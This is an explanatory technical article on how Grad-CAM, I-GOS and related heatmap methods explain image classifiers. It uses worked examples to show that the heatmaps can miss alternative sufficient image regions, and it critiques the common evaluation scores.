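# Grad-CAM and I-GOS: what their heatmaps show and which sufficient image regions they miss

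## Heatmaps, sufficient regions and how heatmaps are scored

Grad-CAM and I-GOS are two methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. Each method produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attention map, which is a grid of numbers laid over the picture. Higher numbers mark the parts estimated to be more important for a given class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the first method in *Grad-CAM*, and Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) introduced the second in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*. Both return one heatmap per picture and class, which is not always enough because a classifier's answer can rest on more than one part of the picture.

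A heatmap may not show every image region that is sufficient for a classifier's answer. In *Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a photograph of a goldfinch to VGG-Net, a standard classifier, which answered "goldfinch". Heatmaps from two different methods each marked an area as important for that answer. A search over pieces of the picture then found three other regions that neither heatmap marks. VGG-Net still answered "goldfinch" with high confidence when shown any one of these regions with the rest of the picture removed. The version of the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2021 is titled *One Explanation is Not Enough*.

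Whether the heatmaps got anything wrong depends on what a heatmap is supposed to show, and that takes some vocabulary.

### From pixels to a confidence

A digital colour picture is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional classifier passes this grid through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, say 3 by 3, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the block by the weights and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture locally resembles the pattern in the weights. A layer has many blocks of weights (channels), so it produces many feature maps. Early layers respond to things like edges, and late ones to patterns more like a beak or a wing. The grids shrink along the way. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps are 14 by 14 in VGG19 and 7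 by 7 in ResNet50, another standard classifier. Training sets the weights by adjusting them bit by bit on a large collection of labelled photographs, such as ImageNet, until most of the classifier's answers are right.

The final layers turn the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score (or logit). Class scores have no fixed scale, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If $y_c$ is the score for class $c$, its probability is

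$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

and this probability is the classifier's confidence in the class. Suppose there are only three classes, goldfinch, lemon and bee, with scores 4, 2 and 1. The confidences are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Now raise the score for lemon to 4 and leave the others alone. Confidence in goldfinch drops to 0.49, though its own score has not moved. Qi and colleagues give this as the reason why confidence sometimes dips as more of a picture comes into view: the new part contains features of some other class.

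The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. One backward run through the network (backpropagation) yields it for every pixel at once, or for every cell of every feature map, so gradients are cheap. They also predict the score of any picture close to the original. If pixel $i$ has gradient $g_i$ and its value changes by $\Delta x_i$, the class score moves by roughly

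$$\sum_i g_i\, \Delta x_i$$

that is, each pixel's change times its gradient, added up over the picture. "Close" is the catch. A picture with half the bird blacked out is not close to the original, and Qi and colleagues object to simple gradient heatmaps on exactly this ground: a tiny change need not resemble a change large enough to alter the answer.

### Nudging, necessity and sufficiency

When a heatmap marks pixels as important, a reader may take this to mean that changing them slightly changes the score, that the model needs them to give the same answer (necessity), or that they are enough on their own for the model to give that answer (sufficiency).

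A room has two reading lamps, each bright enough to read by on its own. Both run off one fuse, and one has a dimmer. Someone who makes small adjustments to see which part changes the light will find only the dimmer. Only the fuse is necessary, since either lamp can be removed as long as the other is on. The fuse and either lamp are sufficient together, so there are two sufficient sets, one of which includes the lamp without a dimmer that the adjustment test missed.

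*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pixel can have a large gradient because a small change to it moves the output, even when the same information is available elsewhere in the picture.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define sufficiency and necessity by what happens when pixels are replaced with a fill image, such as plain black. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier's top answer stays the same when all the other pixels are replaced, and necessary if the top answer changes when only the set is replaced. They also require that no smaller set would do. They prove that the two kinds of set must overlap in any monotonic classifier, meaning one where, if part of a picture is enough to produce an answer, revealing more of the picture never changes it. In such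 a classifier, removing pixels can't change the answer while any sufficient region is still whole, so a necessary set must include part of every sufficient region. If VGG-Net were monotonic, removing any one of the three goldfinch regions would leave the answer unchanged as long as another stayed whole.

Real classifiers are only roughly monotonic. Kelly and Chockler show an example in which ResNet50 outputs "ladybug" when given only a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to their caption, 20 according to their text) changes the output to "eft", a young newt. For the whole photograph, the output is "ladybug" again.

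### Minimal sufficient regions

Shitole and colleagues use a stricter test of sufficiency, one that looks at confidence as well as at the top answer. They divide the picture into a coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, 49 in all, and treat a region as a set of patches. To find the confidence on a region they run the classifier on the picture with every other patch replaced by black or by a heavy blur. (The choice of fill image affects the result, which is a problem for later.) A region $N$ of picture $x$ is a minimal sufficient region for class $c$ if

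$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x) \ \text{ for every smaller part } n \text{ of } N$$

where $f_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$. The bar is relative to the whole picture. If the classifier gives the whole picture 0.80, a region needs 0.72. One sentence in the paper describes the bar as a flat 90%, but the formula is the relative one.

Whether a region counts as sufficient depends a good deal on the confidence threshold. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph of a washbasin, which ResNet50 classifies with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels passes their basic test because "washbasin" is still the top answer, but the confidence on those pixels is 0.04, far below the 0.54 that the 90% test would require. Kelly and Chockler also add a version of their test with a confidence threshold, because they found that explanations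 with much lower confidence than the original picture can be of poor quality.

Without minimality, the definition would be trivial, because the whole picture is always sufficient. Checking that a three-patch region is minimal means testing the three pairs and three single patches inside it. If the classifier were monotonic, testing the pairs would be enough, since a single patch could not pass if every pair containing it failed. The ladybug example is a reason not to assume the classifier is monotonic.

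### The deletion and insertion scores

Many papers grade a heatmap by comparing it with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue that this measures the wrong thing. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a faithful heatmap should mark the road, but that would count as a mistake under this comparison. They proposed two scores that test the heatmap on the classifier instead.

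The deletion test removes pixels from the whole picture, hottest first, and records the classifier's confidence along the way. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the picture removed. Lower is better, since removing pixels that matter should make confidence drop early. The insertion test starts with the fill image and reveals the original pixels, again hottest first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour and revealed inserted pixels over a blur, whereas Qi and colleagues used a heavier blur for both, so the same method can get somewhat different scores in different papers. One of the deletion tests in Trędowicz and colleagues removes the least relevant pixels first, and for that test a higher score is better.

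To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose an image has four patches, A, B, C and D. The heatmap is hot on A and B and nearly cold on C and D, with A hotter than B and C slightly warmer than D. The confidences below are invented.

| Patches moved | Left after deletion | Confidence | Visible after insertion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.96 | none | 0.00 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.94 | A | 0.50 |
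| 2 | C, D | 0.90 | A, B | 0.92 |
| 3 | D | 0.40 | A, B, C | 0.94 |
| 4 | none | 0.00 | A, B, C, D | 0.96 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture. Joining the points with straight lines, the area is a quarter of the sum of the confidences, with the first and last counted at half:

$$\text{deletion} = 0.25 \times (0.48 + 0.94 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0) = 0.68$$

$$\text{insertion} = 0.25 \times (0 + 0.50 + 0.92 + 0.94 + 0.48) = 0.71$$

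In the same example, suppose B and C each score 0.45 alone, any pair that mixes the two halves (such as A with C) scores 0.70, and any three patches score 0.94. The threshold for sufficiency is 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864. The picture therefore has two minimal sufficient regions with no patches in common, A with B and C with D, but the heatmap marks only A with B.

Its insertion score is nevertheless the best possible on this picture. A gives the highest confidence of any single patch, A with B gives the highest of any pair, and all the triples are equal, so no other order of patches gives a larger area under the curve. The confidence is already 0.92 before C and D are inserted, so they can barely raise it. A heatmap can therefore get the best score here while leaving the second region cold.

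The second sufficient region does affect the deletion score, because confidence is still 0.90 after A and B are deleted. But a score of 0.68 could mean either that the heatmap marked the wrong patches or that it marked the right ones and left out another sufficient set. The score also doesn't reward a heatmap for showing the two regions as distinct groups of patches. The order A, C, B, D, which breaks both regions early, improves deletion to 0.63 and worsens insertion to 0.655.

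### Why these two methods, and who still uses them

Grad-CAM became widely used because it is easy to apply. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it to work on a wide range of convolutional networks without retraining or changes to the architecture, and it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. By 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues were comparing their own method with it. I-GOS owes its standing to its scores, having beaten Grad-CAM at both deletion and insertion on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. At Grad-CAM's own resolution on ResNet50, however, it was only slightly better (0.161 against 0.168 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.663 against 0.652 for insertion). Qi and colleagues acknowledge that I-GOS optimises something very similar to the deletion score, so they want the two scores read together. Shitole and colleagues chose Grad-CAM and I-GOS as the existing heatmaps to compare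 with their own display, probably in part because Fuxin Li worked on both I-GOS and their paper.

Grad-CAM is still widely used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives and calls gradient-based methods the reference point for most of that research. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) has a section teaching Grad-CAM to students. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), which tests a new method for image classifiers, includes Grad-CAM among its standard baselines. Kelly and Chockler ran their algorithms on Grad-CAM heatmaps as well as on those of their own tool. Grad-CAM is also heavily used in medicine. It is one of five methods tested on chest radiographs in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) and one of three audited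 on mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists it as common in research on tissue images.

Recent comparisons tend to use iGOS++, the successor to I-GOS, instead of the original. Trędowicz and colleagues cite I-GOS and Grad-CAM but run their tests against iGOS++. Researchers also use iGOS++ with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) uses it as a comparison method, and *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) extends it and includes Grad-CAM among the methods it compares against.

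## Grad-CAM: weighting the last feature maps by their gradients

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, builds its heatmap from the feature maps of a classifier's last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise between semantic content and spatial detail. Its channels respond to patterns such as object parts, and its feature maps are still grids that show where in the image each response occurs. The fully connected layers at the end of a network like VGG lose this spatial information. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to earlier convolutional layers, the heatmaps got steadily worse at locating the object.

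### The algorithm

To make the heatmap for class $c$ on one picture:

1. Run the picture forward through the classifier, and keep the last feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ and the class score $y^c$.
2. Run backpropagation from $y^c$ down to the last convolutional layer. This gives the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its $Z$ cells, to get one weight per channel.
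4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU.
6. Rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the picture by interpolating between cells.

Step 3 in symbols is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

and steps 4 and 5 together are

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

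Backpropagation starts from the class score rather than the confidence, so lowering the scores of rival classes does not add to a feature's weight. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average rise in the class score per unit increase in channel $k$'s response. For the class "goldfinch", a channel that responds to yellow feathers would probably get a positive weight, and one that responds to lemon peel a negative weight. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a partial linearisation of the network, because it treats all the later layers as if they only multiplied each channel by a number and added up the products. Like any gradient, the weight is reliable only for small changes.

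Grad-CAM drops the negative totals to keep only the features that raise the class score. According to the Grad-CAM paper, cells with negative totals probably belong to other classes in the picture. In a test on ImageNet, keeping the negative totals raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Replacing the average in step 3 with a maximum raised it only to 59.96%.

### A 2 by 2 example

Suppose that the last layer has three channels on a 2 by 2 grid:

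$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\quad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and that averaging the gradients gives them the weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5. The weighted sum, before and after ReLU, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right cell is negative because channel 1 adds 0.5 there and channel 3 takes away 1. Dividing by the largest value, 2, gives the heatmap:

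$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

A viewer would notice one hot spot at the top left. The bottom right has less than a third of that heat and would look like a faint tint, and the bottom left would hardly show. The top right looks the same as a cell with no features, although it contains evidence for the class and stronger evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients to show what counts against a class. Here it would highlight only the top right cell.

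Step 6 rescales the heatmap so that its hottest cell is 1, whatever the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a confidence above 0.9999. Its confidence in "tiger cat" was about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, yet the "tiger cat" heatmap still marked the cat. They reasonably present this as robustness to tampering, but it also means that a hot region need not be sufficient, since even the whole altered image was not enough for VGG-16 to classify it as "tiger cat".

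### CAM, the special case

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM). Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in a particular way. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into class scores. If $w_k^c$ is the linear layer's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, then

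$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

leaving out a constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The part in brackets is the CAM heatmap at cell $(i,j)$.

In such a network, raising one cell of feature map $k$ by 1 raises the map's average by $1/Z$ and the class score by $w_k^c/Z$. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of the map, and so is the average gradient. Grad-CAM thus gives the CAM heatmap divided by $Z$, with the negative cells set to zero, and the rescaling cancels the division.

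In the 2 by 2 example, multiplying the Grad-CAM weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5 by the number of cells, four, gives linear weights of 2, 0.8 and −2. The three feature maps average 1.25, 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 2.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 2.3. This matches the sum of the four heatmap cells before ReLU.

On a network of this kind, a cell's heat represents its share of the class score. Sufficiency depends on confidence, and therefore also on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a goldfinch photograph has a class score of 30, with 24 coming from a cell on the head and 6 from a cell on the tail, and that hiding one cell leaves the other's features unchanged. The tail's heat is only a quarter of the head's, regardless of how other classes score. If the only rival class always scores 0, whichever cells are visible, the tail alone still gives "goldfinch" a confidence of 0.998. If the rival always scores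 8, the tail alone gives it a confidence of 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues also had reason to expect evidence in several places. Training with average pooling encourages a network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, because low responses anywhere pull the average down, whereas max pooling counts only the strongest response. In their comparison on GoogLeNet, average pooling located objects slightly better, with a top-1 localization error of 56.40% against 57.78% for max pooling.

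CAM's drawback is that most networks of the time did not end this way. To use it on VGG, Zhou and colleagues removed the layers after the last convolution, added a new convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the network further on 1.3 million pictures. The altered network had a top-1 classification error of 33.40%, compared with 30.38% for the unmodified VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Grad-CAM does not require these changes. But VGG's fully connected layers treat each position differently, so gradients vary from cell to cell and their average can be wrong for any particular cell.

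### How coarse the heatmap is

A Grad-CAM heatmap has only as many independent values as the last feature maps have cells. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG's 14 by 14 grid gives 196 values, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid gives 49, and Shitole and colleagues divide the picture into patches the same way. Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the picture makes it look smooth but adds no information.

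ResNet50's 7 by 7 feature maps go through average pooling and then one linear layer with 1,000 outputs, according to the layer table in *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018). CAM needs this ending, so on ResNet50 Grad-CAM is CAM with the negative cells set to zero.

Software can change the grid size without the user noticing. The *Introduction* to pytorch-grad-cam, a popular library, suggests using the last item in VGG's "features" block as the layer. In the standard PyTorch VGG, this item is the pooling step that follows the last convolution and shrinks the grid to 7 by 7. Two papers can therefore both report "Grad-CAM on VGG" but show heatmaps of different coarseness.

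To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which carries gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones along the way. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines, but they look nearly the same for every class. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, so the "tiger cat" picture shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. The product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM heatmap is zero, so Guided Grad-CAM also misses any sufficient region where that heatmap is zero.

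### Evidence from locating objects

The original evaluation tested whether the heatmaps find objects, agree with another measure of importance and help people. The figures below are from the 2020 journal paper.

ImageNet's localisation task requires a class and a box around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected segment. Grad-CAM with VGG-16 got the class or the box wrong on 56.51% of pictures. The error was 57.20% for CAM on its altered VGG, 61.12% for plain pixel gradients, and 70.92% for c-MWP, another method that works backwards from the class. With five guesses allowed, CAM was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM (45.14% against 46.41%). A lot of the error comes from the classifier. VGG-16 misclassifies 30.38% of pictures, which implies that the box was right on about 62% of the rest.

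On GoogLeNet, which already ends in average pooling, the table gives CAM and Grad-CAM the same error, 60.09%, which is also the figure Zhou and colleagues had reported for CAM. They used a cut-off of 20%, whereas Grad-CAM used 15%, so an exact match from two separate runs would be surprising. The row probably reflects the mathematical equivalence of the two methods on this network rather than a separate measurement.

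This test cannot reward a heatmap for showing a second sufficient region. If the heatmap has two hot segments, the test drops the smaller one before scoring. If a sufficient region lies outside the object, including it can only make the box less accurate. The pointing game cannot reward a second region either, because it checks only whether the single hottest point of the heatmap falls on the object. Grad-CAM beat c-MWP by 70.58% to 60.30% in a version of the pointing game that also gave credit for rejecting classes absent from the picture.

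Even when a heatmap highlights the object, it may not reflect what the classifier learned. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, was the strongest existing method on the pointing game, but that its heatmaps persist when the weights in the classifier's final part are replaced with random numbers. Grad-CAM did better on a similar check in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease, where its heatmaps became nearly uniform when the researchers randomised the network's last layers.

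In an earlier version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps as starting points for a system that outlines objects. In a photograph of two people, the system outlined only the faces. They suggest that Grad-CAM highlighted only the faces because these were the most distinctive parts. To find out whether the clothes were sufficient for the answer "person", they would have had to show the network the clothes without the faces.

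### Evidence from covering patches

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps, which don't depend on human-drawn boxes. To make an occlusion map, they covered one part of the picture at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. They then measured how similarly the occlusion map and the heatmap ranked locations in the picture, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

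Grad-CAM scored higher than the older methods, but its correlation of 0.254 is weak. The correlation was much higher, 0.60, on a network that answers questions about pictures.

Occlusion maps are a poor reference for redundant evidence because they cover one place at a time. In the four-patch example with two sufficient regions, covering any single patch lowers the confidence only from 0.96 to 0.94, since the other region is still whole. An occlusion map based on confidence would therefore be equally faint on all four patches, and a heatmap could match it perfectly without showing that there are two regions. The results also depend on what replaces the covered patches. In a study of breast MRI, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the choice of replacement substantially changed which heatmap methods ranked as most faithful.

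### Evidence from people

Both human studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain heatmaps, and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people can tell which class a visualisation is for. They used four methods to make visualisations for 90 image-class pairs, taken from photographs containing exactly two kinds of object. Forty-three workers chose between the two classes, with nine ratings per visualisation. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, a similar pixel-level method, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37% (the paper's earlier version gives 61.23% for this too). Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM beat chance by only about 11 points. A worker can also recognise a cat from its head alone, so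 a correct answer doesn't show whether the cat's body was a second sufficient region.

In the other study, which was about trust, 54 workers saw visualisations from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for pictures that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation, so workers preferred the better network with either method. They saw one visualisation per network for each picture, and nobody asked them what either network would predict if part of the picture were missing, so a network with three sufficient regions could have received the same rating as a network with one.

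Later work makes the trust result harder to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, although on one measure of visual similarity they stayed close to the originals. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change however many layers were randomized. Images that barely depend on the learned weights are a poor basis for judging how well a network has learned, so the workers may have been responding partly to differences between the two architectures.

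Plain Grad-CAM may not be a good guide to a network's accuracy either. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied it to 90 versions of three networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%, and found no consistent relation between accuracy and one standard measure of heatmap faithfulness. A convincing appearance is also weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM heatmaps of factory defects looked smooth and plausible but did no better on the deletion test than a random order of pixels.

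### The doctor and nurse classifier

The paper's best-known practical result is using Grad-CAM to show that a classifier had learned a gender stereotype. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search, but its accuracy was only 82% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and the classifier misidentified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. It had learned this bias because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

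They added pictures of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the heatmaps had moved to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

Here the heatmaps pointed to a fault that the researchers could confirm in the data and then reduce. They are less useful for showing that the fault is gone. Even if a heatmap highlights the coat, the face alone may still be sufficient, and the classifier could then fall back on the stereotype whenever the coat is out of view. One test would be to cover the coat and stethoscope and see whether the answers still follow gender. The rise to 90% is better evidence of improvement than the new heatmaps, but it too comes mostly from pictures in which the classifier could use both the face and the coat.

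## What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the average of its gradients over the whole feature map, so the heatmap can't show that a channel matters in one part of the image but not in another. Averaging loses nothing when the gradients are the same in every cell, as they are in ResNet50's last layer. In VGG the gradients vary from cell to cell, and critics have found that small objects can then fade from the heatmap, evidence can cancel out, and areas the network doesn't use can be highlighted.

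### Small and repeated objects

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, observed that Grad-CAM does poorly on pictures with several objects of the same class, such as a group of dogs. They explained this with an invented example in which three channels share a grid of 80 cells and each responds to a different piece of the evidence. The first is active in 15 cells, the second in 4 and the third in 2. Each channel's response and gradient are both 1 in its active cells and 0 elsewhere.

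The Grad-CAM weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, which rescale to heat values of 1, 0.27 and 0.13 for the three areas. Every active cell has the same response and the same gradient, so the smaller areas are fainter only because the zeros in the rest of the feature map lower their averages. If the faintest area were a second, smaller goldfinch, a viewer would probably overlook it, even if it was sufficient for the answer.

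The example works only if a channel's gradient is zero wherever the channel is inactive. On ResNet50, a channel's gradient does not depend on where the channel responds, so three channels with equal gradients would get equal weights and nothing in the heatmap would fade. The argument applies to networks like VGG-16, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for most of their tests.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

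$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

In the invented example, setting each coefficient $\alpha$ to 1 divided by the number of active cells gives all three channels a weight of 1. To get coefficients for real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from the requirement that the weights times the summed feature maps add up to $Y^c$. They differentiate this equation twice and solve for $\alpha$. With $Y^c$ as the exponential of the class score, the result reduces to a form that Lerma and Lucas (2022) give in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*:

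$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + S_k\, g_{ij}^k}$$

Here $g_{ij}^k$ is the gradient of the class score at the cell and $S_k$ is the sum of the channel's responses. Where the gradient is zero, $\alpha$ is also zero. In the example, the coefficients are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, and the weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest weight is now less than twice the smallest, instead of 7.5 times.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ by multiplying each picture by its heatmap, which darkens the cold parts, and running VGG-16 on the result. On ImageNet, confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ had the smaller fall on 70.72% of pictures. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the average falls were 19.53% with Grad-CAM++ and 28.54% with Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM did better on how often the darkened picture raised the confidence (21.43% of pictures against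 18.96%). Thirteen people with no background in the field also compared the two methods on 250 pictures. About 44% of their votes went to Grad-CAM++, 22% to Grad-CAM and 34% to "same".

These results support the argument less than they seem to. A heatmap that was equally hot everywhere would leave the picture unchanged and get a perfect average drop of 0, so larger heatmaps tend to score better. *SVD-Fusion CAM* leaves out this measure because earlier work had found a flaw in it. The main tests also average over all pictures, and the paper relies on examples for those with repeated objects.

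Lerma and Lucas found faults in the derivation as well. It has one equation per class but a separate unknown for every cell of every channel, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy the equation. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the responses. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$.

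Their more damaging finding is that the coefficients barely vary in practice. On VGG16, $S_k g_{ij}^k$ is usually small compared with 2, so the coefficients stay close to one half. For one sample picture, they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding zeros and outliers. A nearly constant coefficient has almost no effect after rescaling, leaving Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. In the invented example, coefficients of one half would give weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportions as Grad-CAM's, so the correction for small objects would do nothing.

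The outliers are a separate problem. When $S_k g_{ij}^k$ comes close to −2, the denominator approaches zero and the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude. Across 10,000 pictures, Lerma and Lucas found values as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,240.

They then compared plain Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM with positive gradients only, and Grad-CAM++ on 4,219 pictures that the network classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5. As before, they ran the network on each picture multiplied by its heatmap. With gradients of the class score, confidence was on average 1.24 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high for the positive-gradient version. With gradients of the confidence, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. On a log scale, dropping the negative gradients therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the gain with class-score gradients and nearly all of it with confidence gradients.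 "Equivalent" is a slight overstatement for the class-score version.

Dropping negative gradients means that no channel can have a negative weight, so evidence against the class no longer lowers the heatmap's values. In the earlier 2 by 2 example, if the gradients within each channel all had the same sign, the top right cell would go from zero to a quarter of the maximum, even though the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it there.

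The advantage of Grad-CAM++ also doesn't hold on every network. In *AgroVisNet*, a plant disease study, the average drop was 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5% for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) found a wider gap, 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also had the better deletion score (0.081 against 0.110) and insertion score (0.888 against 0.774). Its heatmaps covered the whole hand, while the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps were tight around the fingers, which looked more precise but left out context that the network was using. Both studies used small networks and 200 test pictures, so they don't overturn the ImageNet result, but they are a good reason not to assume that Grad-CAM++ is an upgrade.

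### Evidence that cancels out

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, removed the averaging altogether. HiResCAM multiplies each response by the gradient at the same position, and only then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

As with Grad-CAM, the usual last steps are to set negative totals to zero and rescale.

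A classifier with one channel and two positions, left and right, is enough to show the difference. If its class score is a weighted sum of the responses at the two positions, the gradient at each position is that position's weight. The table gives the values for left and right, before negative totals are set to zero.

| What goes wrong | Responses | Gradients | Average gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
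|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM hides a used position | 4, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 4, −1 |
| Grad-CAM marks an unused position | 2, 6 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |

In the top row the class score is 4 − 1 = 3, and only the left position raises it. But the gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. In the bottom row the class score of 2 comes entirely from the left position, yet Grad-CAM makes the right position three times as hot because the channel responds more strongly there. A real network has hundreds of channels, and their errors may add up or partly offset each other.

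In both rows the HiResCAM values add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds, apart from a constant, for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. In such a network, the hot cells are exactly the cells that raise the class score. On networks with global average pooling, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM and CAM. VGG has several fully connected layers, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM can disagree there, and neither is guaranteed to highlight exactly the cells that raise the score.

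*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes existing CAM methods, including HiResCAM, as heuristic and lacking a solid theoretical framework. This criticism is fair for HiResCAM on VGG but too harsh for the networks the proof covers.

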